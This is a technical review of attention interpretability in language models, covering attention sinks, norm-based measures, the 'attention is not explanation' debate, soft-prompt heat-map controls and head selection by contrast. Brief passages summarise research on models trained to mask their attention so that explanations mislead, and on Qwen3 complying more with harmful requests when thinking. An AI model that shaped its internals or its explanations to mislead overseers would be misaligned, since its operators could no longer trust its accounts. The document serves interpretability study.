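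Position could explain part of the pattern. In all five openings, the token with the most attention is also the last one before the model's own words, and nearby tokens often get extra attention. The DASD-4B-Thinking result doesn't settle this, because "We" is the first word of that model's reasoning, just as "Okay" is in Qwen3. The Mid-Think ratios suggest that position isn't the whole explanation, since the line break received more attention than the "Okay" that followed it.

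Those ratios also don't fit the table well. When "Okay" directly followed the empty tags, it received more attention than the line break. With the invented tag between them, the line break received more, yet MATH500 accuracy was 92.3% in both cases. Which of the two tokens ranks higher on the map evidently doesn't determine how well the model reasons.

The behavioural tests show that the word "Okay" matters, but they don't show that attention to it sustains the reasoning. Changing "Okay" to "We" changes the model's next words, and those words influence everything after them. Yang and colleagues could have separated this effect from the effect of attention to "Okay" by leaving the word in the text and stopping later positions from attending to it.

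### Soft prompts that attend to one another

*All You Need is One* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a heat map as the starting point for a new kind of soft prompt. Liu and colleagues trained 10 soft tokens for T5-Base, with separate vectors in every layer, and averaged attention over all heads and encoder layers. They used RTE, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The soft tokens attended mostly to one another and little to fixed parts of the template, such as the words "sentence 1:", which the question's own tokens did attend to. T5's encoder has no causal mask, so the soft tokens could have attended to the whole question.

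Liu and colleagues take this as a weakness of ordinary soft prompts, but the finding concerns the soft tokens' rows. In this design, the model discards the output at those positions after each layer and inserts new vectors, so any information from the question at those positions would have been lost anyway. The soft tokens can influence the answer only through their columns, when the question's tokens attend to them.

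Liu and colleagues note that they analysed scores from before the softmax, which can be negative. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged, so a score of 3, and the colour that represents it, may mean a large share of attention in one row and a tiny share in another. A map of these scores shows how a head divides its attention only if the reader also knows the other scores in the row.

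Their alternative, the capsule prompt, adds the average of the input's vectors to a single trained vector in each layer. The capsule attended to the template words and drew attention from the whole input. Across six tasks, T5-Base averaged 77.51% with it and 76.94% with P-Tuning v2, a standard method that trains soft tokens in every layer. But on RTE, the task used for the map, P-Tuning v2 scored 81.98% and the capsule 79.78%, even though P-Tuning v2's soft prompts had the apparently worse attention pattern.

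### Attention mass and attention lift

The more tokens a group contains, the more attention it will tend to receive. Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *MUX*, allowed for this when they measured attention to continuous thoughts, the vectors that some models generate in place of written reasoning. Their attention mass, $\alpha_{\text{lat}}$, is the total weight that an answer token gives to all $K$ continuous thoughts. Their attention lift divides this by the share that the thoughts would get if attention were uniform over the $N_{\text{pre}}$ preceding tokens:

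$$\text{lift} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{lat}}}{K / N_{\text{pre}}}$$

Suppose an answer token follows 60 others, six of which are continuous thoughts with attention weights of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. Their total mass is 0.12. Uniform attention would give them 6/60, or 0.10, so the lift is 1.2. If the question were longer and 240 tokens came before the answer, the uniform share would fall to 0.025 and the same mass would give a lift of 4.8.

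MUX trains each continuous thought to represent a particular stretch of written reasoning. Suleymanzade and colleagues compared it with CODI, an earlier method that doesn't specify what each thought should represent. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and gave both models school mathematics problems. They measured attention only in the last layer and at five tokens that lead into the answer: a marker that ends the reasoning, "The", "answer", "is" and a colon.

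| Measure | MUX | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Lift, all five tokens | 0.633 | 0.542 |
| Lift, final colon | 0.544 | 0.295 |

At the colon, the MUX model also gave the continuous thoughts more total attention than the CODI model did on 91.8% of problems. Suleymanzade and colleagues conclude that MUX makes better use of its continuous thoughts. Yet all four lifts are below 1, so both models gave the thoughts less than a uniform share of attention. Despite the nearly twofold difference at the colon, the models had similar accuracy, 56.7% for MUX and 55.6% for CODI. Measuring only the last layer could also miss information that the answer positions collected from the thoughts in earlier layers.

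### Attention sinks

Many heads give most of their attention to a token that has nothing to do with the task. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found this while trying to save memory on long texts. When they kept only the keys and values of the most recent 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 5,158. When they kept those of the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. It was still only 5.60 when they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, which suggests that the model's predictions depended on having tokens at the start of the text, but hardly on what those tokens were.

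In Llama-2-7B, heads in all but the first two layers attended heavily to the first token. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no token is a good match. The head has to put the leftover weight on some token, and the first tokens tend to receive it because every later position can attend to them.

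Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how common attention sinks are. They counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token of a 64-token text was above 0.3. Uniform attention would give about 0.07.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
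| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The sinks still appeared with random text, so they can't depend on what the text means. Repeating one token gave every position a similar representation in these models and spread the attention out. Gu and colleagues also trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a sigmoid in place of the softmax, so the weights no longer had to sum to 1. No sinks appeared, which supports Xiao and colleagues' explanation.

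Sinks can also form elsewhere in the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports these weaker sinks in 11 model families. Most arise in the middle layers, and some last only a few layers. Gu and colleagues cite earlier findings of sinks at words that carry little meaning. The line break after Qwen3's closing think tag could plausibly be a sink, but nobody has shown this.

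Learned tokens can also become sinks. Xiao and colleagues trained a model of 160 million parameters with an extra learned vector at the start of every text. Perplexity was 18.01 with that vector and the latest 1,023 tokens in memory, but 1,235 without the vector. The model depended on the vector even though it carried no instruction. A soft prompt at the start of the input could likewise attract attention because of its position, whatever behaviour it was trained to produce.

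Sinks also complicate attention lift. Suppose 60 tokens come before the answer, the first is a sink, and the others get equal weight. If the sink takes 46% of the attention, the continuous thoughts have a lift of about 0.55. If it takes 71%, their lift is about 0.29. A stronger sink in the CODI model could therefore produce much the same gap at the colon, even if neither model favoured the continuous thoughts over ordinary words. Leaving the first token out of both the mass and the count would test this.

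### Multiplying weight by size

In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens, so even a large weight on it may add very little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring each token's contribution by the length of the vector it actually adds:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

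Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ as it enters the attention step, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's final matrix, which can stretch some vectors and shrink others. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed value of size 0.01 adds a vector of size 0.008. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed value of size 1 adds a vector of size 0.1. The second contribution is over twelve times as large, although the token would look far paler on a heat map.

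Kobayashi and colleagues tested the measure on BERT, an early Google language model, with 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gave heavy attention weight to punctuation and to the special tokens that mark where a passage starts and ends, but by this measure those tokens contributed little. For the separator token, the attention weight and the size of the transformed value had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave the token more attention tended to give it a smaller transformed value. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

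Sinks with equally large attention weights can contribute very different amounts to a head's output. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied image models and found two kinds of sink that look the same on a heat map. In early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, so a head could add almost nothing by attending to them. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. A soft token that steers a model could plausibly work by broadcasting, since it can also add a similar vector at many positions.

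Interventions confirmed the difference: setting a sink's value vector to zero had little effect for the first kind but disrupted the model for the second. Blocking attention to a sink of the first kind was also disruptive, even though the sink contributed almost nothing, because the other tokens' contributions grow when it is blocked. A soft token with a tiny value vector could have the same effect, which the norm-based measure misses.

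The measure also ignores direction. Two long contributions can cancel each other, and a short one can matter if later layers are sensitive to it. A contribution's effect also depends on its size relative to what is already in the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the measure to account for this relative size and found that attention between tokens changed BERT-like models' internal vectors less than researchers had assumed. Contribution sizes are better evidence than weights, but they don't settle the wider dispute over whether attention explains a model's output.

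### Controls for a heat map

A dark column over a soft token is informative only if something else in its place would have looked paler. Four controls can test this:

1. Compare the soft token with its neighbours, then move it and see whether the attention moves with it. This tests for the effects of position, including sinks at the start and extra attention to recent tokens.
2. Allow for the number of tokens, for example by reporting lift as well as mass.
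3. Replace the soft token with norm-matched random tokens, which are untrained vectors of the same length pointing in random directions. This shows whether any unfamiliar vector of that size would attract as much attention.
4. Put an ordinary token, such as a line break or a common word, in the same place.

Matching the random vectors to the soft token in length matters because a much shorter vector might fail to attract attention for that reason alone. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token jumps at around the second layer, where that token's residual-stream vector becomes unusually long.

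Xiao and colleagues' line breaks are an example of the fourth control, and they changed the interpretation. Yang and colleagues used the same control when they swapped "Okay" for "We" in Qwen3-8B, but they reported only accuracy and length. If "We" had drawn as much attention as "Okay" while the model kept its no-think behaviour, the dark column over "Okay" would have reflected the token's position, not its role as a trigger.

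The controls also show how much of the attention weight comes from training. Suppose a soft token receives an average weight of 0.20, norm-matched random tokens receive 0.18, and a line break in the same place receives 0.17. Most of the 0.20 then comes from the position, and training accounts for at most 0.02 or 0.03. The soft token may still change the answer a great deal through its value vector.

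## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

A soft token could pass all four controls, drawing far more attention than anything else put in its position, and that attention might still have little effect on the model's answer. Researchers have debated whether attention weights explain a model's output since 2019, at first in small classifiers that labelled film reviews and hospital notes. Suppose an attention heat map of a negative review has a dark cell over "waste", and someone concludes that this word made the model call the review negative. That conclusion assumes that a high weight marks a word that mattered to the output, and that different weights would have produced a different output. If the map comes from a deep layer, it also assumes that the position under the dark cell still represents the word that entered there.

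### High weights and important words

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the first two premises. Most of their models were bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word in both directions and build a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. Each word has exactly one weight, so the map can be drawn without combining heads or layers.

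They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word, and leave-one-out measures how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

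| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts (baseball, not hockey) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital summaries (diabetes) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions needing two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings order just over two thirds of word pairs the same way, compared with half by chance. That is a weak basis for identifying the word responsible for a prediction. Jain and Wallace add that neither comparison measure is the ground truth, although attention agreed poorly with both.

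The last column comes from a simpler model with no LSTM, in which each word's vector depends only on that word. Attention matched importance much better in this model. An LSTM mixes neighbouring words into each vector before the attention layer, so the weight on a position applies to more than one word. Jain and Wallace doubt that much can be learned from such a simple model, but the comparison is useful because a transformer also mixes words, in every layer.

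In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) called the correlation results convincing but offered a different test of whether the weights mean anything. They trained a small network that processes each word in isolation, and varied the weights it used to combine them. On film reviews, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. For diabetes, the scores were 0.753, 0.699 and 0.404. So the LSTM's weights pick out words that are useful for the task. This is a weaker claim than the first premise, because weights can be useful on average without identifying what decided a particular case.

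### Different weights with the same prediction

To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's word vectors and output layer fixed and changed only the attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output, even when one word had received most of the attention. For one negative review, the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive, and shuffling changed this by a median of 0.006.

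They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is the original set of weights and $\tilde\alpha$ the replacement. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures the distance between them and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when they put weight on none of the same words. TVD, half the summed change in the predicted probabilities, was limited to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum distance. In the negative review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and got essentially the same prediction. Diabetes was an exception, because changing the weights did change the output when the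 model had found evidence of the disease, probably because a few words in the notes are enough to identify it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention weights are the output of a trained component, but Jain and Wallace had set them by hand, one text at a time, without showing that any model would produce them. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. The average film review in the data has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it would be surprising if only one set of weights could produce that number.

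They applied these objections in three other tests. First they trained models with the attention fixed at equal weights. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news articles. They excluded the news tasks on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." Next they retrained the ordinary model with eight random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary from seed to seed. The weights barely changed on short film-review sentences but varied a lot on hospital notes without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those notes less impressive.

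The last test used whole adversary models, each trained to match the original model's predictions while moving its attention elsewhere. It also supplied the adversaries' attention weights to the small word-by-word network.

| Task | F1, original | F1, adversary | Distance between weights (JSD) | Small network, original's weights | Small network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
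| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Review sentences | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

These results partly support both sides. On film reviews, a complete model can attend to very different words and classify just as well, so Jain and Wallace's result wasn't only an artefact of setting weights by hand. But the adversary's weights were much worse at identifying the useful words, and on both review tasks they were worse even than equal weights.

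*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) reports that, in most tasks, its models learned to put far less attention on chosen words while staying within two points of their original accuracy. A model could do this by passing information about those words to neighbouring positions and attending to the neighbours.

### From one attention layer to many heads

None of these numbers transfers directly to Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads and passes their outputs through many more layers before predicting anything. The argument about alternative weights does carry over, and for transformers there is a proof. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked when one could change a head's weights without changing its output. The changes $\delta_j$ have to satisfy

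$$\sum_j \delta_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0$$

A change to the attention weights must satisfy $d_v + 1$ equations to keep a head's output the same and the weights summing to 1, where $d_v$ is the number of entries in each value vector. There is one unknown per token, so a text with more than $d_v + 1$ tokens always allows a nonzero change. Softmax weights are all positive, and a small enough change keeps them positive. For example, if three tokens have values of 10, 0 and −10, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an output of 5, and so do weights of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so its weights can change in this way in any text of more than 65 tokens, and a long reasoning trace leaves far more room for such changes.

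Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection applies here too, since the proof doesn't show that the model's queries and keys could produce the alternative weights. It does show that part of a heat map can have no effect on the output. When Brunner and colleagues subtracted that part, leaving what they call effective attention, a large peak over the separator token in BERT's middle layers disappeared.

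In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added up to 2 to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all layers and heads of running language models. This raised mean attention to those tokens by 16 to 24%, but retrieval of earlier context didn't change in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA. It may have got worse in a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, and in OPT-1.3B gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the computation in their hidden states rather than through the attention they receive.

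That conclusion goes too far, because a hidden state can only affect another position through attention. The intervention was also weak. In OPT the mean weight rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and Dangal and Shakya checked the rise only at a distance of five tokens, while the missing effects were at 40 to 90. The rise is also smaller than expected. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, which should raise the weight by far more than 24% unless these tokens already held around 80% of the attention. The experiment shows only that the models tolerate slightly more attention to function words, so the attention they already give those words may still affect the output.

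The first premise can be partly rescued if one learns which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, deleted random parts of the input to language models and measured how the probability of the original answer changed. They then fitted one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ per head so that a weighted sum of attention would predict these changes:

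$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $s$ is a part of the input, such as a sentence, and $\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention it gets from head $h$ in layer $\ell$, averaged over the answer. On new texts, the scores did about as well as methods that delete parts of every text, with a fraction of the computation. They worked even where a plain average over heads was quite inaccurate. The scores were also used to find which parts of a model's written reasoning had influenced its final answer. The evidence still comes from the deletions, however, and attention extends it with little computation. Coefficients fitted to ordinary words may not suit a soft token, whose value vectors could be unusually long or short in the heads that matter.

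A single score per token has another limit. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer cannot compute its output by adding up a fixed score for each token, except in trivial cases. If the input changed from "perfect" to "perfect perfect", an additive model's output would rise with the extra copy. In a transformer, the copies have identical value vectors and the attention weights sum to 1, so a head's output is the same for one copy or ten, and the same reasoning applies in every later layer. The proof ignores the positional information that real models have. But when Leemann and colleagues trained unmodified BERT and GPT-2 models on data that followed an additive rule, the models still gave nearly constant outputs for repeated words.

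They propose two numbers per token instead, an importance $s$ and a value $v$:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

$F$ is the log odds of the predicted class. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so it would raise the prediction if it stood alone but has little effect beside other words. In tests that deleted up to ten words, this model's error in predicting the new output was up to 70% lower than its closest competitor's.

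Cohen-Wang and colleagues' scores work even though they are additive. This is compatible with the proof, because the scores only had to rank the effects of deletions, while the proof concerns exact outputs over all possible texts. For a soft token, the two numbers correspond to the weight $a$ and the value vector $v_0$ in the single-layer formula, and a heat map shows only the weight.

### Whether a deep position still stands for its token

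Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, looked for heads that link a word such as "Labradoodle" to "dog". They report that by the middle layers, the vector at each position was much less similar to that position's input embedding. They also shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the attention heat maps still looked linguistically structured. They rejected the method, concluding that attention in deep layers can't be read as a relation between words.

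The scrambling result is the better of the two. If an attention pattern looks just as meaningful after the words are shuffled, its appearance is no evidence about the words. This fits the attention sinks that form even in random text. However, Abdelhalim and colleagues name only one model for their attention experiments, BERT, in a figure caption. They also report no numbers for these experiments, so a map could have changed a great deal after scrambling and still look structured.

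Falling similarity to the original embedding is poor evidence that a position has lost information about its token. Brunner and colleagues saw a similar fall in BERT after layer 4. But a linear map trained to undo the model's transformations recovered the right token from the last layer 93% of the time, so the information was still there in a different form.

They also used gradients to estimate how much of each position's vector came from its own token. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. The passages averaged 58 tokens, so an even split would have given each token under 2%. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at 30% of positions. A position in the deep layers is therefore usually still recognisable as its token, even though most of its vector came from other tokens.

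For models that read left to right, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never lead to the same final vector. Given the earlier tokens, the vector at a position identifies the token there. Billions of comparisons in six language models turned up no collision. So mixing doesn't erase a token's identity in these models, but the vector also depends on the earlier tokens, and a head may be using that information instead. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when models were given text split into single characters, many of the whole words could be decoded from the hidden states. A high attention weight on one letter might therefore reflect attention to a word.

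*LLMs Explain't* gives good reason to distrust captions such as "this head connects *Labradoodle* to *dog*". Attention weights in deep layers are still meaningful because they describe exactly how a head divided its attention between positions, but they don't show what information each position held.

For soft tokens, the third premise depends on placement. In a left-to-right model, it holds in every layer for a soft prompt taken as a whole if the prompt starts the input, because no other text mixes into those positions. The columns for ordinary words are less reliable, since a dark column may reflect information that the word picked up from the soft prompt.

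When a soft token is placed after the question to steer the model, the attention weights on that token are the ones in doubt, because a head that gives it a high weight may be retrieving a summary of the question stored at that position. Comparing the token's value vectors across many questions would show how much they vary with the question. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem does not apply here, because it covers a finite vocabulary and a soft token can be any vector.

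### Plausible and faithful explanations of a soft token

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on the kind of explanation one wants. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what the model did. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, attribute three tests of faithfulness to Jacovi and Goldberg: removing what the explanation marks as important should change the output substantially, removing what it marks as unimportant should change the output little, and two models that behave the same should get the same explanation.

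The adversary models come close to failing the third test, since they performed as well as the originals on film reviews despite having very different attention maps. Whether this counts against attention depends on what the map is supposed to explain. An explanation by input importance describes which inputs the output depends on, so it should be the same for two models that behave identically. An explanation by mechanism describes how a particular model gets from input to output, so it should differ when the models work differently. Jain and Wallace mainly criticized attention as a measure of importance, and on that they were largely right. Their results leave open whether attention can help explain mechanism.

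A reader of a film review can at least see that "waste" is a negative word, but a soft token has no readable meaning to check. Readers also expect the soft token to matter before they look at the attention map, so almost any dark column over it will seem convincing.

Running the model with and without the soft token shows directly whether it is important, so attention weights aren't needed for that. They might help show which of several soft tokens matter, or at what stage of the answer. Kadem and Zheng note that removal tests mislead when components are redundant. For example, if ten soft tokens all do the same job, deleting any one of them may change nothing.

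Even a perfectly faithful attention weight shows only where information came from, not how that information affects the output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word, which models sometimes obey and sometimes don't. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word's mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 both times. These averages over heads could hide one head that differed, but the overall attention pattern was almost the same whether the model obeyed or not.

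When a head attends to an ordinary word, readers use the word's meaning to guess what the head picked up. If the word is "waste", they assume it was something negative. They can't do this for a soft token. Suppose one steering token makes the model answer in French and another in German, and a head gives each of them a weight of 0.3. The two attention maps would be identical, so they wouldn't show which language to expect.

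## Selecting attention heads by contrast

Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads, too many to examine one at a time. Researchers therefore use contrast-based head selection: they run a model under two conditions, such as thinking on and thinking off, and shortlist the heads that differ most between them for testing. However, a head can differ between two runs for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study.

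### The procedure

Most studies of this kind follow the same steps:

1. Run the model on each prompt twice, changing one thing between the runs, such as the control token.
2. Give every head a score in every run.
3. For each head, subtract its score in one condition from its score in the other, and average over the prompts.
4. Rank the heads by this difference.
5. Keep the heads above a cut-off, such as the top ten or the top 5%.

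Write $x_n^+$ for the run on prompt $n$ with the token and $x_n^-$ for the run without it. Over $N$ prompts, the contrast for head $h$ is

$$\Delta_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[S_h(x_n^+) - S_h(x_n^-)\right]$$

Everything then depends on the score $S_h$. The simplest choice is the attention that the head gives to the token:

$$S_h^{\text{att}}(x) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\sum_{j \in T} a^h_{ij}$$

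Here $T$ contains the token's position (or several positions, for a soft prompt) and $Q$ contains the positions whose attention the score includes, such as the first ten tokens of the answer. For a real comparison, the second run needs something else in the token's place, because otherwise its score is zero and $\Delta_h$ is just the attention weight from the first run.

A second score measures how far the head's output points in a chosen direction:

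$$S_h^{\text{dir}}(x) = \langle W_O^h\, o^h(x),\, u \rangle$$

The matrix $W_O^h$ maps the head's output $o^h(x)$ into the residual stream, and $u$ is a direction there, such as one that makes the word "wait" more likely. Because this score uses the head's output, it depends on value vectors as well as attention weights.

The third option is to train a probe, a small linear classifier that tries to tell from the head's output which condition a run came from:

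$$S_h^{\text{probe}} = \text{share of new runs where } \mathbb{1}[w_h \cdot o^h(x) + b_h > 0] \text{ gives the right condition}$$

Probe accuracy already compares the two conditions, so it needs no subtraction. With equal numbers of runs in each condition, guessing gives 0.5.

These scores can disagree completely. Suppose a head adds the vector (1, 0) to the residual stream in one condition and (−1, 0) in the other. A probe can separate the conditions perfectly, but if the direction that affects the answer is (0, 1), the head's alignment with it is zero in both conditions.

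Probe accuracy is especially unhelpful for comparing runs with and without a soft prompt. A prompt placed before the question tends to shift a head's output in a consistent direction, and a probe could detect this shift in hundreds of heads. If they all score close to 100%, ranking them by accuracy does little to identify which heads matter.

Researchers can also compare keys. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) measures how far a token's key moves when a question to which the token is irrelevant is replaced with one to which it is relevant. It keeps the sets of keys that move more than a threshold. In Qwen3-8B, four heads share each set, so this method would rank 288 sets rather than individual heads. It wouldn't work on a soft prompt placed before the question, because changing the question doesn't change the soft prompt's keys.

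### Thinking on and off in Qwen3-4B

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, used a contrast to study why Qwen3 models comply with harmful requests more often when thinking is on. They gave Qwen3-4B harmful requests in both modes and looked at the moment when it produces its first token. For each head, they found the position with the highest attention weight,

$$m_h(x) = \arg\max_j\, a^h_{ij}$$

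where $i$ is the position that produces the first token. They then looked for heads in which $m_h$ changed between modes. In head 16 of layer 10, for example, it moved from the word "assistant", the 13th token, to the empty span between the think tags, the 17th. The heads with the strongest influence were mostly in the lower layers.

Measuring at the first token keeps differences in the answer's text or length from affecting the comparison, because the model hasn't written anything yet. The score also filters out many attention sinks, because heads that give most of their attention to the start of the prompt do so in both modes and show no shift.

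However, the empty span exists only in no-think mode, where it comes between "assistant" and the answer. A head that always attends to a recent formatting token would shift its attention to the empty span even if it had no role in refusal. Running the same comparison on harmless requests would help settle this. If the same heads shifted just as often, the shift would look like a response to the template.

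The highest weight is also a crude measure because it doesn't reflect how much the weights change. A head counts as having shifted if its weights on two positions are 0.31 and 0.30 in one mode and 0.30 and 0.31 in the other. It doesn't count if its attention to the empty span rises from 0 to 0.45 while another position still gets 0.50.

Yan and colleagues checked their selection by comparing the effect of removing the chosen heads' outputs with that of removing the outputs of the same number of random heads in each layer. Removing the chosen heads weakened the model's internal signs of refusal more. Matching the layers makes the comparison fairer, since a change in a low layer can disturb every layer above it.

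Another of their results suggests that the shift isn't enough to produce refusal. They fine-tuned the model on school mathematics and looked again at the quarter of heads that had shifted most often. The share of prompts showing the shift fell by only 0.8%, while the refusal signal at the empty span fell by 44% in the later layers. The heads were still attending to the same place, but the information they read there, or how later layers used it, had changed.

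### Contrasts between reasoning steps

Researchers can also contrast parts of a single response. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that distinguish straightforward reasoning from changes of course. Their method, CREST, splits a model's reasoning into steps at each blank line. It labels a step "non-linear" if it contains a keyword such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and "linear" otherwise. For each head, it trains a probe to predict this label from the head's output at the end of the step.

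In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, some probes were more than 85% accurate. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure at random tokens, accuracy was close to chance.

They next tried to change the reasoning by altering the outputs of the 7% of heads with the best probes. After each step, they subtracted a multiple of each head's average output on non-linear steps, or added it for the opposite effect. One solution that normally took 17 steps took 12 with the subtraction and 45 with the addition. Over 100 problems, the average number of steps also changed with the strength of the intervention. When they did the same to the 7% of heads with the worst probes, the average stayed near its usual 23.

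The intervention is better evidence than the probes. The labels come from keywords, so a probe could succeed just by detecting that "Wait" appeared a few words earlier, and the test at random tokens doesn't rule this out. But the worst-ranked heads are a weak control for the intervention. The best-ranked heads were more common in deeper layers, so the two groups may differ in depth as well as in what they encode. Random heads from the same layers would have been a better control.

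The cut-off is also a problem. Zhang and colleagues used 7% of heads in this test and 10% in their description of the method, then settled on 38% because it worked best on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. They also report CREST's results on those problems, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17.8% to 20.0% and average length fell from 17,034 tokens to 13,388. Because they had tuned the cut-off on the same problems, these figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat. And if steering works best on more than a third of all heads, those heads are hard to describe as a small specialised group.

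Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, asked which heads attend to the steps that a solution needs. After a reasoning model finishes thinking, it writes a short final solution $\mathcal{F}$. For each head, they scored each earlier step $s$ by the attention it received from that solution, divided by the number of tokens in the step:

$$S_h(s) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{F}}\sum_{n \in s} a^h_{mn}$$

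They took correct answers to 300 fairly easy questions, had three language models label each step as essential or redundant, and kept only the labels all three agreed on. A head's ranking accuracy is the share of essential–redundant pairs in which the essential step scores higher. Three essential steps and two redundant ones make six pairs, so a head that orders five correctly has an accuracy of 83%.

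The best head reached 95% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96% in a 7-billion-parameter one, while most heads were at or below 50%. Differences in length or wording between runs can't explain this result, because both kinds of step come from the same response. But the position of the steps could, because models often write redundant checks after they have found the answer. A head that attends more to earlier text might therefore rank the steps well without responding to their importance. Ranking the steps by position alone would show how much of the 95% is explained by position.

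Nie and colleagues also scored the steps in correct solutions to AIME24 problems and deleted some before the model wrote its final solution. Deleting the 30% of steps with the highest scores reduced the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right, while deleting the 30% with the lowest scores made little difference. The scores therefore identify steps that the solution depends on. But the test deleted text without altering any heads, so other heads may carry the information from those steps into the answer.

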